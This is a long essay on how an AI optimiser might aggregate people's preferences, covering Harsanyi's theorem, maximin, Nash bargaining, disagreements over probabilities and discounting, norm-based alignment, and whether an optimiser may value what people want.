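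Harsanyi wasn't persuaded. In Segal's summary, he replied that a lottery doesn't create an equal allocation, because one person still ends up with everything and the other with nothing. He also replied that a planner shouldn't welcome the coin for sparing her a hard decision, since nothing forces her to follow it. Another problem arises after the toss. If the coin favours Clara, the optimiser can give her the kidney or toss again, and if it always prefers a toss to a gift, it will toss forever. It can stop only by taking into account that Ben has already had his chance, so its choices must depend on things that could have happened but didn't. People who toss coins usually do think like this, so that dependence may be acceptable.

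Someone who wants to keep Independence can describe the results more finely, so that "Clara gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Clara gets the kidney because the hospital picked her" are different outcomes. If Clara and Ben care about the difference, their utilities already reflect it, and the optimiser can go on adding them. If neither of them cares, Pareto indifference means the optimiser must rank the two outcomes equally. *Ellsberg’s Paradox and the Value of Chances* also looks for a solution in what we value, and argues that one thesis about value can help with both fair lotteries and a puzzle about betting on an urn.

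The conflict gets sharper when people's needs differ slightly. In the discussion under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a commenter imagines six people who want the same slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fair. But if one of them likes pie a little more than the others, rolling the die gives a strictly lower expected sum of utility than giving her the slice every time.

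Giving up expected utility isn't enough to reach Diamond's conclusion. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, start from a single ranking of how good each prospect is for whoever faces it, which need not satisfy Completeness, Continuity or Independence. They prove that, given three fairly weak axioms related to the Pareto principle and impartiality, this individual ranking determines a unique ranking for the group. The group's ranking still ranks the toss and the gift equally, so anyone who agrees with Diamond must also reject one of those three axioms.

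### Putting the worst-off first

Under maximin, the optimiser makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. If it values each outcome at the lowest utility anyone has in it, it can choose a lottery that everyone likes less than another available one, as the machine that picked P did. It avoids this if it works out each person's expected utility first and then chooses the lottery where the lowest of these is highest. A lottery that everyone prefers has a higher minimum, so the optimiser respects unanimous preferences. But it then violates Independence, because it ranks a coin toss for the kidney above giving the kidney to either person outright.

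It also has trouble with sequences of choices, as another example from the discussion under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* brings out. Two people, x and y, have these utilities for three outcomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The optimiser will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with an equal chance of each. Maximin picks B in either case, so x and y each expect 1. An optimiser that adds picks A in the first case and C in the second, so x and y each have an even chance of 0 or 4 and expect 2. Before they know which choice is coming, both want the optimiser to add.

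If the maximin optimiser could plan in advance, it would agree with them, because "A in the first case, C in the second" gives each person an expected utility of 2. But once it faces A and B, it will prefer B. So by dropping Independence, the optimiser ends up making plans it will later want to abandon. The commenter suggests using this to argue for adding without assuming that the optimiser meets the VNM axioms. We would instead require that no other rule be better in expectation for everyone, whatever the probabilities of the choices the optimiser might face.

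A defender of maximin can reply that if the choice turns out to be between A and B, x gets 0 when he could have had 1, and it's little comfort that he would have done well in the other case. This reply is strongest for a single choice with high stakes. If similar choices keep coming up and the gains even out, x has much less to complain about.

Maximin also needs more information than summing does. Adding 10 to all of Clara's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but it can change who counts as worst off. One solution is to put everyone on the 0-to-1 scale and then maximise the minimum. The economist Yves Sprumont derived a rule of this kind, "relative egalitarianism", from axioms that don't require the optimiser to have VNM preferences.

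People's attitudes to risk offer another way to give priority to the worse off. In some alternatives to expected utility theory, people give extra weight to a lottery's worst results. McCarthy and colleagues show that if the ranking of individuals' prospects works this way, the group's ranking gives extra weight to the people who do worst. But such a ranking may violate the Pareto principle. A suitably strong version of that principle, combined with their impartiality axiom, implies ranking by the expected total again.

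### Nash's solution and the power of threats

Bargaining theory asks what people would agree to, given what each of them gets if they can't agree. John Nash (1950) proposed four conditions on a solution:

- It is efficient, so no other option is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- It doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of anyone's utility function.
- If the situation is symmetric, both people gain equally.
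- If some options that nobody chose become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

The only rule that meets all four conditions maximises the product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. The proof starts with the option N that has the largest product. Both people's utilities can be rescaled so that each person gets 0 without an agreement and 1 from N. No available option can then have gains that total more than 2, because mixing a small enough chance of it with N would give a product above N's product of 1. So every option lies in the triangle of points whose gains total at most 2. If the whole triangle were available, symmetry and efficiency would select N. By the fourth condition, removing the points that aren't available doesn't change that choice.

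Suppose Clara and Ben can split a dollar, but only if they agree on how. If Clara's share is s and each person's utility equals their share, the product of their utilities is s(1 − s), which equals ¼ − (s − ½)². It is largest at s = ½, so they get 50 cents each. An optimiser that adds their utilities with equal weights ranks every split equally, because the total is always 1.

Nash's rule can give cautious people a smaller share. If Clara's utility equals her share s of a dollar and Ben's is the square root of his share, the product of their utilities is s√(1 − s), which is largest at s = ⅔. Clara gets about 67 cents because Ben is more worried about ending up with nothing.

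Threats distort the result much more. If Clara can destroy $20 of Ben's money without losing anything herself, failing to agree leaves him at −20. His gain from an agreement is then 1 − s + 20, and the product is s(21 − s). This rises until s = 10.5, well past the dollar they are dividing, so Clara gets the whole dollar. If they could also bargain over Ben's own money, she would get another $9.50 from him. Even the power to destroy 50 cents would raise her share to 75 cents. The rule counts everything Clara refrains from destroying as part of what Ben gains by agreeing.

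The main alternative, due to Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, makes each person's gain proportional to the most they could gain. With the $20 threat, the most Clara could gain is 1 and the most Ben could gain is 21, so she gets 21/22 of the dollar, or about 95 cents. We could ignore threats when working out what happens without an agreement, but then people might misreport their preferences to improve that starting point.

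Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that no optimiser with VNM preferences can always choose as either rule does. The proof uses the conflict from the kidney case, since both rules can rank a coin toss above either of its results. They propose discarding the options that are worse for somebody than no agreement, then adding with range normalisation. This restores Independence, but the weights again depend on the list of options, and threats still have an effect. In the $20 case their method maximises s + (21 − s)/21, which is largest at s = 1, so Clara still gets the whole dollar.

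### Morality as a deal

The economist Robin Hanson thinks of morality as a deal. On this view, we look for arrangements that give people more of what they want than they would get without an agreement, and we don't have to decide which wants are good. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010), Wei Dai describes Hanson's approach as an attempt to take everyone's preferences into account, including those of past, future, and merely possible people. These people can't negotiate, so the deal must be partly imaginary, and Wei Dai doesn't think Hanson has worked out how much weight each of them should get. Giving equal weight to every logically possible utility function would achieve nothing, because each one has an exact opposite that cancels it out.

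A deal has to leave everyone who could block it at least as well off as they would be without it. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives an example in which this requirement conflicts with the VNM axioms. One agent has a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. Another has the same utility function, but for staples. Without an optimiser they will probably fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning.

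Each agent therefore expects 0.3 from a fight. If the optimiser makes paperclips for certain, the staple agent gets 0 and would rather fight, and the same is true of the paperclip agent if the optimiser makes staples. An even lottery gives each agent 0.5. So an optimiser that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting has to prefer the lottery to both of its results, which violates Independence. An optimiser that adds the agents' utilities with equal weights has no preference among the lotteries, and with even slightly unequal weights it would give one agent everything.

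Some commenters rejected the requirement itself. Freeing a captive makes her kidnapper worse off, but that is no reason to leave her captive. One thought it was enough that nobody could predict who would lose. The commenter who had raised the problem replied that people must be unable to predict this even after studying the optimiser's design in detail. Otherwise they would have a reason to study it and try to shut the project down if they were going to lose.

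Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested making the optimiser's utility function depend on a coin toss. The agents would toss the coin before building the optimiser, then build a paperclip maximiser on heads or a staple maximiser on tails. Each agent still expects 0.5. The finished machine has one definite goal and never has a reason to toss again, so its preferences meet the VNM axioms. They also fit Harsanyi's formula, with a weight of 1 for one agent and 0 for the other. But the toss has to be binding, because the loser can expect nothing from the machine and might still win a fight.

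The commenter who had raised the problem found this unsatisfying, because the two agents choose the odds themselves and the resulting machine doesn't represent what they jointly prefer, which is still a lottery. Another commenter asked what a "joint preference" was supposed to be. That seems the right question, because neither agent violates the VNM axioms. Each wants its own goal and accepts the toss because 0.5 is more than 0.3. The inconsistency appears only if we treat the pair as a single agent. We have to do that if we want a ranking of outcomes for the group as a whole, but not if we think of morality as a deal.

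### When people disagree about the probabilities

The proof of Harsanyi's theorem uses the same probabilities to work out everyone's expected utility. If people have different beliefs, they can agree on what to do for incompatible reasons.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for not fighting and −5 for losing, which is fatal. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning. Even at 85%, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1, so both prefer it to no duel. But whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. An optimiser that gives the men equal weights will therefore oppose the duel, whatever it believes about their chances.

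Unequal weights help only if they are extreme. If the men's weights are v and w, the total is v − 5w if the first man wins and w − 5v if he loses. Unless one weight is more than five times the other, neither total is positive, so no probability of winning can make the duel better than no duel. To respect the unanimous preference, the optimiser must heavily favour one man and think he is fairly likely to win. According to Gilboa and colleagues, earlier work by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin had shown that no optimiser can combine people's utilities and beliefs in this way and respect every unanimous preference unless it lets one person dictate.

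Gilboa and colleagues keep expected utility and weaken the Pareto principle. The gentlemen agree only because their disagreement about the odds cancels out their disagreement about who should win, which Gilboa and colleagues call "spurious unanimity". Their version of the principle requires the optimiser to share everyone's indifference between two options only when people agree on the probabilities of the options' results. They prove that this holds exactly when the optimiser's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities.

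The result about probabilities is surprising, since the condition includes no rule for combining beliefs. One step of the proof shows how it arises. Suppose everyone gives rain a probability of ½. They are then all indifferent between a bet that pays a prize if it rains and a bet that pays the same prize if it doesn't. The optimiser must be indifferent too, so it must also give rain a probability of ½.

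The drawback is that an optimiser may now overrule people about something they all want. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement isn't a good enough reason for society to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it. Averaging beliefs is also questionable if the optimiser knows more than the people do. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, suggests that the optimiser could use its own probabilities to work out what each person would prefer, so that Harsanyi's theorem applies again. But it would then be adding up idealised preferences instead of the ones people have. For events such as wars or elections, it may also be unclear whose probabilities are the most accurate.

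### When some people are more patient

People also differ in how much they care about the future, and adding can then make an optimiser inconsistent over time. Pitis illustrates this with a person who has two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. The total values of four plans are:

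| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the best plan by the same calculation is to play for one more day. So the person puts off work every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table. A household robot that adds up the preferences of an impatient Ben and a patient Clara could do the same.

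Pitis proves that this problem is general. If people can discount the future at different rates, no optimiser that evaluates each situation without regard to the past can at once meet the VNM axioms, satisfy Pareto indifference, give everyone some weight and stick to its plans. Roughly, it would need a single discount rate that matched everybody's.

Pitis lets the optimiser track how much time has passed. By the first day's values, play on the second day is worth 0.25 and work is worth 0.27, so an optimiser that keeps to those values will start work on time. It still adds, but each day the weight of play relative to work falls to five ninths of its previous value. For a group, this means that the most patient people will eventually control almost everything. An optimiser can avoid this if it revises its plans, and Pitis discusses a compromise that gives up some consistency in return for fairness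 between generations.

### When people can't decide

Completeness is perhaps the easiest VNM axiom to doubt, but recent work suggests that dropping it changes less than one might expect. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026) represents an undecided person by a set of utility functions. She finds one lottery at least as good as another only if all her functions rank it at least as high, and she reserves judgement when they conflict.

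The ordinary Pareto principle then implies that each of the optimiser's utility functions is a weighted sum that uses one function from each person. But the optimiser may ignore most of the possible combinations. Kurata and Nakamura add a second principle, that if nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, the optimiser mustn't either. They prove that if everyone's functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, this principle holds exactly when the optimiser's functions include a weighted sum for every combination of people's functions.

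So adding is still possible, but it may not produce a decision. Suppose Clara can't decide whether the compromise plan Z is worth 0.6 or 0.3 to her, while Ben gives it 0.6. With equal weights, Z's total is either 1.2 or 0.9, and the total for Ben's favourite, X, is 1. The optimiser must reserve judgement between Z and X, and if it has to act anyway, it needs some other reason for its choice.

### Following agreed norms

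Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI designers should stop treating humanity's combined preferences as the target. They doubt that people's preferences are complete or comparable enough to add, and they also raise practical objections. Working out what everyone wants and planning the whole world's affairs accordingly would take an unmanageable amount of computation. No developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. If someone did try, the attempt would probably concentrate a great deal of power in the hands of the system's creators.

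They also think designers misread the data they collect. Developers commonly train language models on many people's pooled judgements of which answer is better. But raters usually judge whether an answer is harmless or truthful, not what they themselves want. If most raters don't notice a particular kind of insult, pooling their ratings will produce a system that insults people. In another of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, yet it may be right to give copyright holders a veto.

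Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many AI systems, each following norms that the affected people have negotiated for its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user within limits that protect others. Nobody would need a single scale for ranking all possible outcomes, so the proposal gives up Completeness for society as a whole. It also goes further than the other alternatives to adding, because it treats preferences as evidence of people's values, not as the final standard.

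One worry is that people won't agree on norms. The paper answers that designers can often use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. Systems that can seriously harm others are more difficult, and the paper expresses the hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards for them. It adds that agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

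That last point is plausible for traffic rules, which people can agree on without settling most of their other disagreements. It's less convincing where a norm determines who gets something scarce, such as the kidney, because people then have to settle the same conflict that the weights would have settled. Negotiation also favours whoever can make the best threats, as Clara did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement needs a fair starting point, and they lean towards the stricter requirement that nobody could reasonably reject the norms. That would rule out Clara's threat, but only by relying on a judgement about which demands are reasonable, and people's preferences alone don't provide that judgement.

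## The case that values may concern what others want

The rules for combining preferences so far leave the optimiser without wishes of its own about what people want. But an optimiser could have such wishes. It might value a world in which people want to be smarter, even if the wanting has no further benefits and nobody else shares its taste. There is a short argument that this would be perfectly rational:

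1. The VNM axioms restrict the form of an agent's preferences, not their subject.
2. What people want is part of the outcome.
3. So an agent can want people to want to be smarter and still meet every axiom.

The axioms don't require the agent to add up people's utilities either, since they concern only that agent's preferences. Harsanyi needed the Pareto principle to link those preferences to other people's.

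### What the axioms leave open

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five axioms, one more than this account gave. The fifth, Reduction, requires the agent to treat a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. All five are about how preferences fit together. Transitivity, for instance, rules out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Any ranking without such a circle satisfies it, whether the options are drinks or outcomes such as "everyone wants to be smarter", "half of them do" and "nobody does".

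Logic similarly rules out believing both that it's raining and that it isn't, but we have to look outside to find out which is true. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*, from a Stanford University project in the 1950s, makes this comparison between value theory and the formal conditions on rational belief. It calls the conditions necessary, so a rational agent may have to meet others as well.

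Several commenters on the LessWrong post *My main problem with utilitarianism* made the same point. One wrote that decision theory takes the utility function as given, and that ethics is for working out what belongs in it. Another said that a rational agent maximises some utility function, which needn't be a sum or an average of how well individuals do. A third wrote, "Not all of your values matter to me," and said that if someone likes murdering small children for its own sake, nobody else has to give that preference any positive value.

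Utilities belong to complete states of the world, including people's minds, so people's wants are part of the outcome. *What we talk about when we talk about maximising utility* explains that if a husband and wife each want both of them to be happy, adding their utilities doesn't count each person's happiness twice, though it may seem to. Each spouse assigns a utility to the whole state in which both are happy, not to separate pieces of happiness. An economist may leave wants out of her description of outcomes for convenience, but this is her own assumption about what the agent cares about and doesn't follow from the axioms.

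It's also common to judge actions by their consequences without wanting to add utilities. The blog post *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011) defends the view that only consequences matter and that no preference is immoral in itself, but rejects adding utilities because different people's utilities have no common unit. An optimiser can still choose an exchange rate between them, and the blogger seems to have one, since the post also says it's right to value one's mother much more than a random stranger in Mongolia.

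Harsanyi's theorem shows that anyone who meets the VNM axioms and never goes against a unanimous preference (the Pareto principle) must act on some set of weights for people's preferences. The blogger avoids this conclusion by doubting the axioms. The argument from the form of the axioms suggests keeping them and giving up the Pareto principle instead.

### Ben, Cara and the swimming pool

Suppose a town with two residents, Ben and Cara, has money for one project. It can build a swimming pool (X) or put on public lectures (Y), which will leave both of them wanting to be smarter. Neither has this desire now, and neither will ever develop it under X. By their current preferences, X has a utility of 1 for each of them and Y has 0.8. We assume these utilities are on an agreed common scale.

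The optimiser values an outcome at the sum of their utilities, plus 0.5 for each person who wants to be smarter.

| | Ben | Cara | Sum | Bonus for wants | Optimiser's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (pool) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Y (lectures) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 |

The optimiser puts on the lectures even though both residents prefer the pool. Its preferences still meet the VNM axioms, because it assigns a number to every outcome and prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. If doing nothing is worth 0 to everyone, including the optimiser, then the optimiser is indifferent between the pool, which it values at 2, and a lottery with about a 77% chance of the lectures, which it values at 2.6, and otherwise nothing (2 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 0.77). Ben and Cara, whose preferences also meet the axioms, would choose the pool over that lottery at any odds.

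With a bonus of less than 0.2 per person, the optimiser would build the pool. But making the bonus smaller doesn't remove the problem. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved that if a method of valuing outcomes depends on anything besides people's utilities, and responds continuously to the amount of some good, it must sometimes rank an outcome above one that everybody strictly prefers.

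We can see why by cutting the bonus to 0.01 per person. Suppose the lectures improve until Ben and Cara each value them at 1, the same as the pool. The optimiser now values the pool at 2 and the lectures at 2.02. If the pool then comes with a free ice cream for each of them, worth 0.005, both strictly prefer the pool, but the optimiser values it at only 2.01, so they get the lectures. The same thing happens however small the bonus is, as long as each ice cream is worth less than the bonus.

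Kaplow and Shavell were arguing against more familiar principles, such as that rewards should go by merit or that the punishment should fit the crime. They weren't thinking about people who want others to want things. But anyone who values these principles for their own sake, and not only for their effects on people's utilities, is in the same position as the optimiser with its lectures. That may make the optimiser's position look less eccentric, though Kaplow and Shavell would take it as a reason to give up the familiar principles too.

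The size of the bonus does affect how badly the optimiser can treat people. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) relaxes the Pareto principle by letting the optimiser go against a unanimous preference by at most a fixed amount, ε, on its own utility scale. If ε is small, the optimiser's utility function must be close to a weighted sum. In the town, when both residents think an option is worse, bonuses of 0.5 can make the optimiser prefer it by at most 1, and bonuses of 0.01 by at most 0.02. An optimiser that cares only slightly about what people want is therefore almost a utilitarian, even though it breaks the Pareto principle.

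### Favouring people for what they want

A method can favour certain wants without ever going against a unanimous preference. In a comment on the 2001 result, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang pointed out that it covers one society at a time, with one set of utility functions. A method could depend only on utilities within each society and still treat different societies differently, for reasons unrelated to utility. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree in their reply, but say this doesn't help the principles they were attacking, since those principles apply within a single society.

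An optimiser could use the gap by giving double weight to people who already want to be smarter. That would help them in conflicts with everyone else, but it wouldn't express a preference for people to have that desire. The optimiser would have no reason to put on the lectures, because Ben and Cara would each have a fixed weight and both prefer the pool. If the optimiser instead doubles a person's weight in any outcome where that person wants to be smarter, the lectures score 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 against 2 for the pool, and the optimiser again overrides both residents' preferences.

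Weakening the Pareto principle doesn't help either. Pitis assumes only that the optimiser is indifferent whenever everybody is, so if everybody except a sociopath is indifferent, the optimiser may choose the opposite of what the sociopath wants. This allows negative weights. An optimiser that gave Ben and Cara a weight of −1 each would score the pool at −2 and the lectures at −1.6, and would choose the lectures. But if the lectures and the pool were each worth 1 to both residents, even the weaker principle would forbid preferring the lectures. So it lets the optimiser choose the lectures by giving the residents' preferences negative weight, but not out of concern for what people want.

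### Whose wish it is

Now suppose that Ben and Cara care about each other's wants. Each adds 0.3 to the utility of any outcome in which the other wants to be smarter. Each cares about what the other wants, not about the other's utility, so neither utility depends on the other. The pool is still worth 1 to each of them, and the lectures are now worth 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. An optimiser that adds their utilities, with no bonus of its own, will choose the lectures, which total 2.2 against 2 for the pool. Both residents prefer the lectures because of the effect on the other, so the optimiser isn't overriding anyone. An optimiser that refused to count preferences about other people's lives would ignore both additions of 0.3 and build the pool.

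The lectures affect Ben and Cara the same way in both versions. The Pareto principle forbids choosing the lectures in one version and requires it in the other, though the versions differ only in whether the wish belongs to the residents.

This is even clearer if we remove the additions of 0.3 and Ben's sister Ruth moves to the town. She cares only about her neighbours' wants, and gets 0.5 of utility for each of the two who wants to be smarter. With equal weights, the total for the pool is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the total for the lectures is 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. The first optimiser gave them exactly these values, so the utility function that led it to override everybody in a town of two is the ordinary utilitarian sum in a town of three.

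The optimiser might count itself as one of the people whose wishes it adds up. If it's a mayor, she lives in the town too, so her wishes have some claim to be included. Molavi Vasséi, in *Bayesian Rationality, Equiprobability, and Rule Utilitarianism as a Cooperative Game*, describes Harsanyi's theorem as giving a separate social welfare function for each moral agent, who has personal preferences as well as moral ones. The mayor's personal wish that people be curious would then count in her moral ranking as one resident's wish among others. However, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights, so she could give herself a weight of a million and the result would still be a weighted sum. The Pareto principle protects Ben and Cara from her only if something else limits the weight she gives herself. A planning office is a harder case, because it isn't obvious that an office's wishes should count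 at all.

A reader of Demski's essay *Comparing Utilities* showed another way the group's membership matters by imagining someone who always wants the opposite of what everyone else wants. Demski suggested a simpler version, a person whose preferences are the reverse of one particular member's. Once this person joins, there is no option that everyone prefers to another, so a rule that only requires the optimiser to follow unanimous preferences no longer constrains it. Demski accepted that this might justify weakening the principle in extreme cases, or giving such a person no weight. Unanimity may be rare in a large and varied population even without such a person, so an optimiser that values curiosity would seldom face a unanimous preference to override.

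Harsanyi's argument and the argument from the form of the axioms are therefore compatible, since the first concerns what follows from the VNM axioms together with the Pareto principle, and the second concerns what the axioms allow without it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call the Pareto principle an expression of "ethical individualism", a moral view about where value comes from. The disagreement is over that view, and over whether the wish for people to want something belongs to somebody whose wishes count.

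### Two comments from LessWrong

A commenter on LessWrong went further and argued that human values can't be split into a utility function for each person and a rule for combining them. One reason was that when the number of people varies, adding utilities can favour a huge population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are wonderful, and averaging them can favour a single superb life over many very good ones. The commenter also worried that if one person's utility grew without limit, either rule would require sacrificing everyone else. Splitting human values this way also didn't seem to make them easier to specify, since writing down one person's utility function would be as hard as writing down all of human values.

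These reasons don't establish the conclusion. The reasons about population don't apply to a fixed group such as Ben and Cara. The Continuity axiom already rules out an outcome of infinite utility, because any chance of it, however small, would beat every ordinary outcome. For utilities that are merely very large, the optimiser can choose a small weight. Another reader doubted the huge-population example, arguing that people have poor intuitions about large numbers and that a life barely worth living is still worth living.

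The swimming pool example is a better argument for the commenter's view. If the pool and the lectures are each worth 1 to Ben and 1 to Cara, then every rule that starts from their two utilities must rank the projects equally, whether it adds, multiplies or takes the minimum. An optimiser that prefers the lectures has values that no such rule can express. Many people may have values like this. Someone might think it sad if everyone lost all curiosity, even if they were all perfectly content. A defender of splitting can answer that this person is part of humanity too, so the sum already includes their regret. To rebut this, the commenter would have to say that the loss would be bad even if nobody minded it.

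A commenter on *Comparing Utilities* described a different way of caring about others. He counts what he thinks they should prefer. He doesn't count their actual preferences, because he has no access to them, or his predictions of those preferences. He weights each person by roughly the inverse square of "empathetic distance", so if Cara is twice as distant from him as Ben is, her weight is about a quarter of Ben's. He said the results usually come close enough to what people really want for him to pass as an altruist. He was only describing what he does, not recommending it to others.

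This differs slightly from wanting people to have certain wants. Suppose the commenter thinks Ben should want to be smarter. He'll then value an outcome in which Ben becomes smarter, whether or not Ben ever wants to be. If the lectures made Ben want to be smarter but didn't make him smarter, Ruth would be delighted, while the commenter's method would give no value to the change in what Ben wants.

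Demski replied that an altruist can aim to respect people's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The commenter also said that improvements that hurt nobody were only a minimum standard for agreement, and that he would often choose a change that hurts somebody instead. Demski agreed that an altruist will do this, because any weighted sum sometimes favours a change that helps one person and hurts another. But the commenter, unlike Demski, doesn't accept the Pareto principle even as an aspiration, so Demski's argument for using a weighted sum doesn't apply to him.

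### Imposing one's will

Ben and Cara could complain that the optimiser with the bonus is imposing its will on them. They know what the pool and the lectures would be like, their preference for the pool harms nobody, and they're the only people who have to live with the result. Only the optimiser wants the lectures. Since Ben and Cara would both refuse them, the lectures seem to benefit the optimiser more than them, though it may say that it's acting for their benefit.

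The complaint is especially awkward for an optimiser that doesn't believe in objective values, because if values depend on somebody's attitudes, it can appeal only to its own. If wanting to be smarter is good whatever anyone thinks, the optimiser can claim that Ben and Cara have missed this, and the dispute becomes a familiar one about paternalism.

One reply is that an optimiser that adds utilities also imposes its will. Clara and Ben wanted different plans, and their preferences didn't determine how to weight their utilities. The optimiser had to choose the weights, and its choice decided who got what.

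The reply works when preferences conflict, but Ben and Cara both prefer the pool. If their weights are v and w, the pool scores v + w and the lectures score 0.8v + 0.8w. The pool scores higher for every pair of positive weights, so disagreement about the weights can't justify choosing the lectures. An optimiser that only adds scores with positive weights may disappoint people, but it never chooses an option when everyone in the group would prefer another available one, whereas the optimiser with the bonus can.

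Still, the complaint shouldn't depend only on whether somebody else wanted the result. Suppose an optimiser gives Ben a weight of 100 and Cara a weight of 1. It will take 0.9 of utility from Cara to give Ben 0.01, because 100 × 0.01 is more than 0.9. A second optimiser weights them equally and adds a bonus of 0.01 for each person who wants to be smarter. It will never lower their combined utility by more than 0.02 to get the bonus. Cara would probably find the second optimiser much less overbearing, although only the first obeys the Pareto principle.

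A critic of the bonus can add that a fair rule for setting weights needn't mention any particular want. Range normalisation, for instance, treats Ben and Cara alike whatever they care about. The bonus also treats them alike, since each of them adds 0.5 by wanting to be smarter, but it favours that want over others. Someone who thinks an optimiser must be impartial between wants as well as between people will object to the bonus however small it is, and the need to choose weights doesn't answer that objection.

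### Is it irrational to override everyone?

AlexMennen warned that a machine that doesn't add utilities can make a choice that is worse for everyone. That's true of the optimiser with the bonus, but "worse for everyone" means worse by Ben's and Cara's preferences. By its own preferences, the optimiser does better, scoring 2.6 instead of 2. It also has no circular preferences that a trader could exploit.

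Trying to make the optimiser more respectful can make its preferences circular. Suppose we tell it to follow any preference that Ben and Cara share, and to use its own values, including the bonus, only when they disagree. Then add a tennis court, which is worth 1.5 to Ben and 0.7 to Cara and leaves neither of them wanting to be smarter.

| Choice | Ben prefers | Cara prefers | Optimiser's values | It chooses |
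|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool or lectures | pool | pool | not used | pool |
| Lectures or tennis court | tennis court | lectures | 2.6 and 2.2 | lectures |
| Tennis court or pool | tennis court | pool | 2.2 and 2 | tennis court |

The optimiser now prefers the pool to the lectures, the lectures to the tennis court, and the tennis court to the pool. It would pay a little to swap the pool for the tennis court, a little more to swap that for the lectures, and a little more again to get the pool back. So this attempt to respect unanimity makes the optimiser violate the VNM axioms, which it satisfied when it overrode people. Harsanyi's theorem implies that no other fix would satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto principle while keeping an independent concern for what people want.

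Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams questioned that standard. They see no great difficulty in assuming that a person often decides what is right in the light of moral considerations, but they say it begs a large question to assume that rationality requires her to submit all her decisions to a single criterion. On their view, the town's planner could care about both unanimity and curiosity without combining them into one number. But she would still need some way to choose when the pool, the lectures and the tennis court were all on offer, and comparing them in pairs would not settle it, because each loses to one of the others.

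On a broader view of rationality, a rational choice is one that responds properly to reasons, a definition that is accurate, if unhelpful, according to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Preferences can then be irrational because of what they are about, not only because of their form. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. His preferences can satisfy every VNM axiom, but most people would call them irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to ignore agony.

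If a shared preference is a reason for action, an optimiser that ignored Ben and Cara's might be making a mistake of this kind. But the optimiser with the bonus counts the loss of 0.2 to each of them and gives more weight to the change in their wants. To call that irrational, we would have to say that nothing can outweigh a unanimous preference. The two gentlemen who agreed to a duel are a counterexample for cases where people's beliefs conflict. Ben and Cara agree about the facts, so their preference has a stronger claim, but whether it must always take priority is a question about how to treat people. An optimiser that answers this question wrongly makes a moral mistake, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a moral mistake is also a failure of rationality.

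The charge of irrationality is easier to defend when the optimiser's only aim is to serve Ben and Cara by their present preferences. A trustee with that aim would defeat her own purpose if she put on the lectures, and the bonus would be an error by her own standards. Few parents, however, want only to give their children what they already want. A father who encourages his daughter's curiosity against her present wishes is therefore not being inconsistent, even if he may be wrong to do so.

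## Counting only preferences about one's own life

An optimiser with no wishes of its own can still act on somebody's wish about what people should want, just by adding up the utilities of a group that includes someone like Ruth. This is because Harsanyi's theorem applies whatever people's preferences are about. Some of these wishes are less kind than Ruth's. A neighbour may want Ben to stay ignorant, or to have less than other people because of his religion. One response is to remove external preferences, which are preferences about other people's lives, from everyone's utility function before adding.

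### A pool or a theatre

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin first published the best-known argument for counting only preferences about one's own life in The New York Review of Books in February 1976. The University of Texas law school had once refused to admit Black applicants, and he wanted to show why no count of the public's preferences could have justified that.

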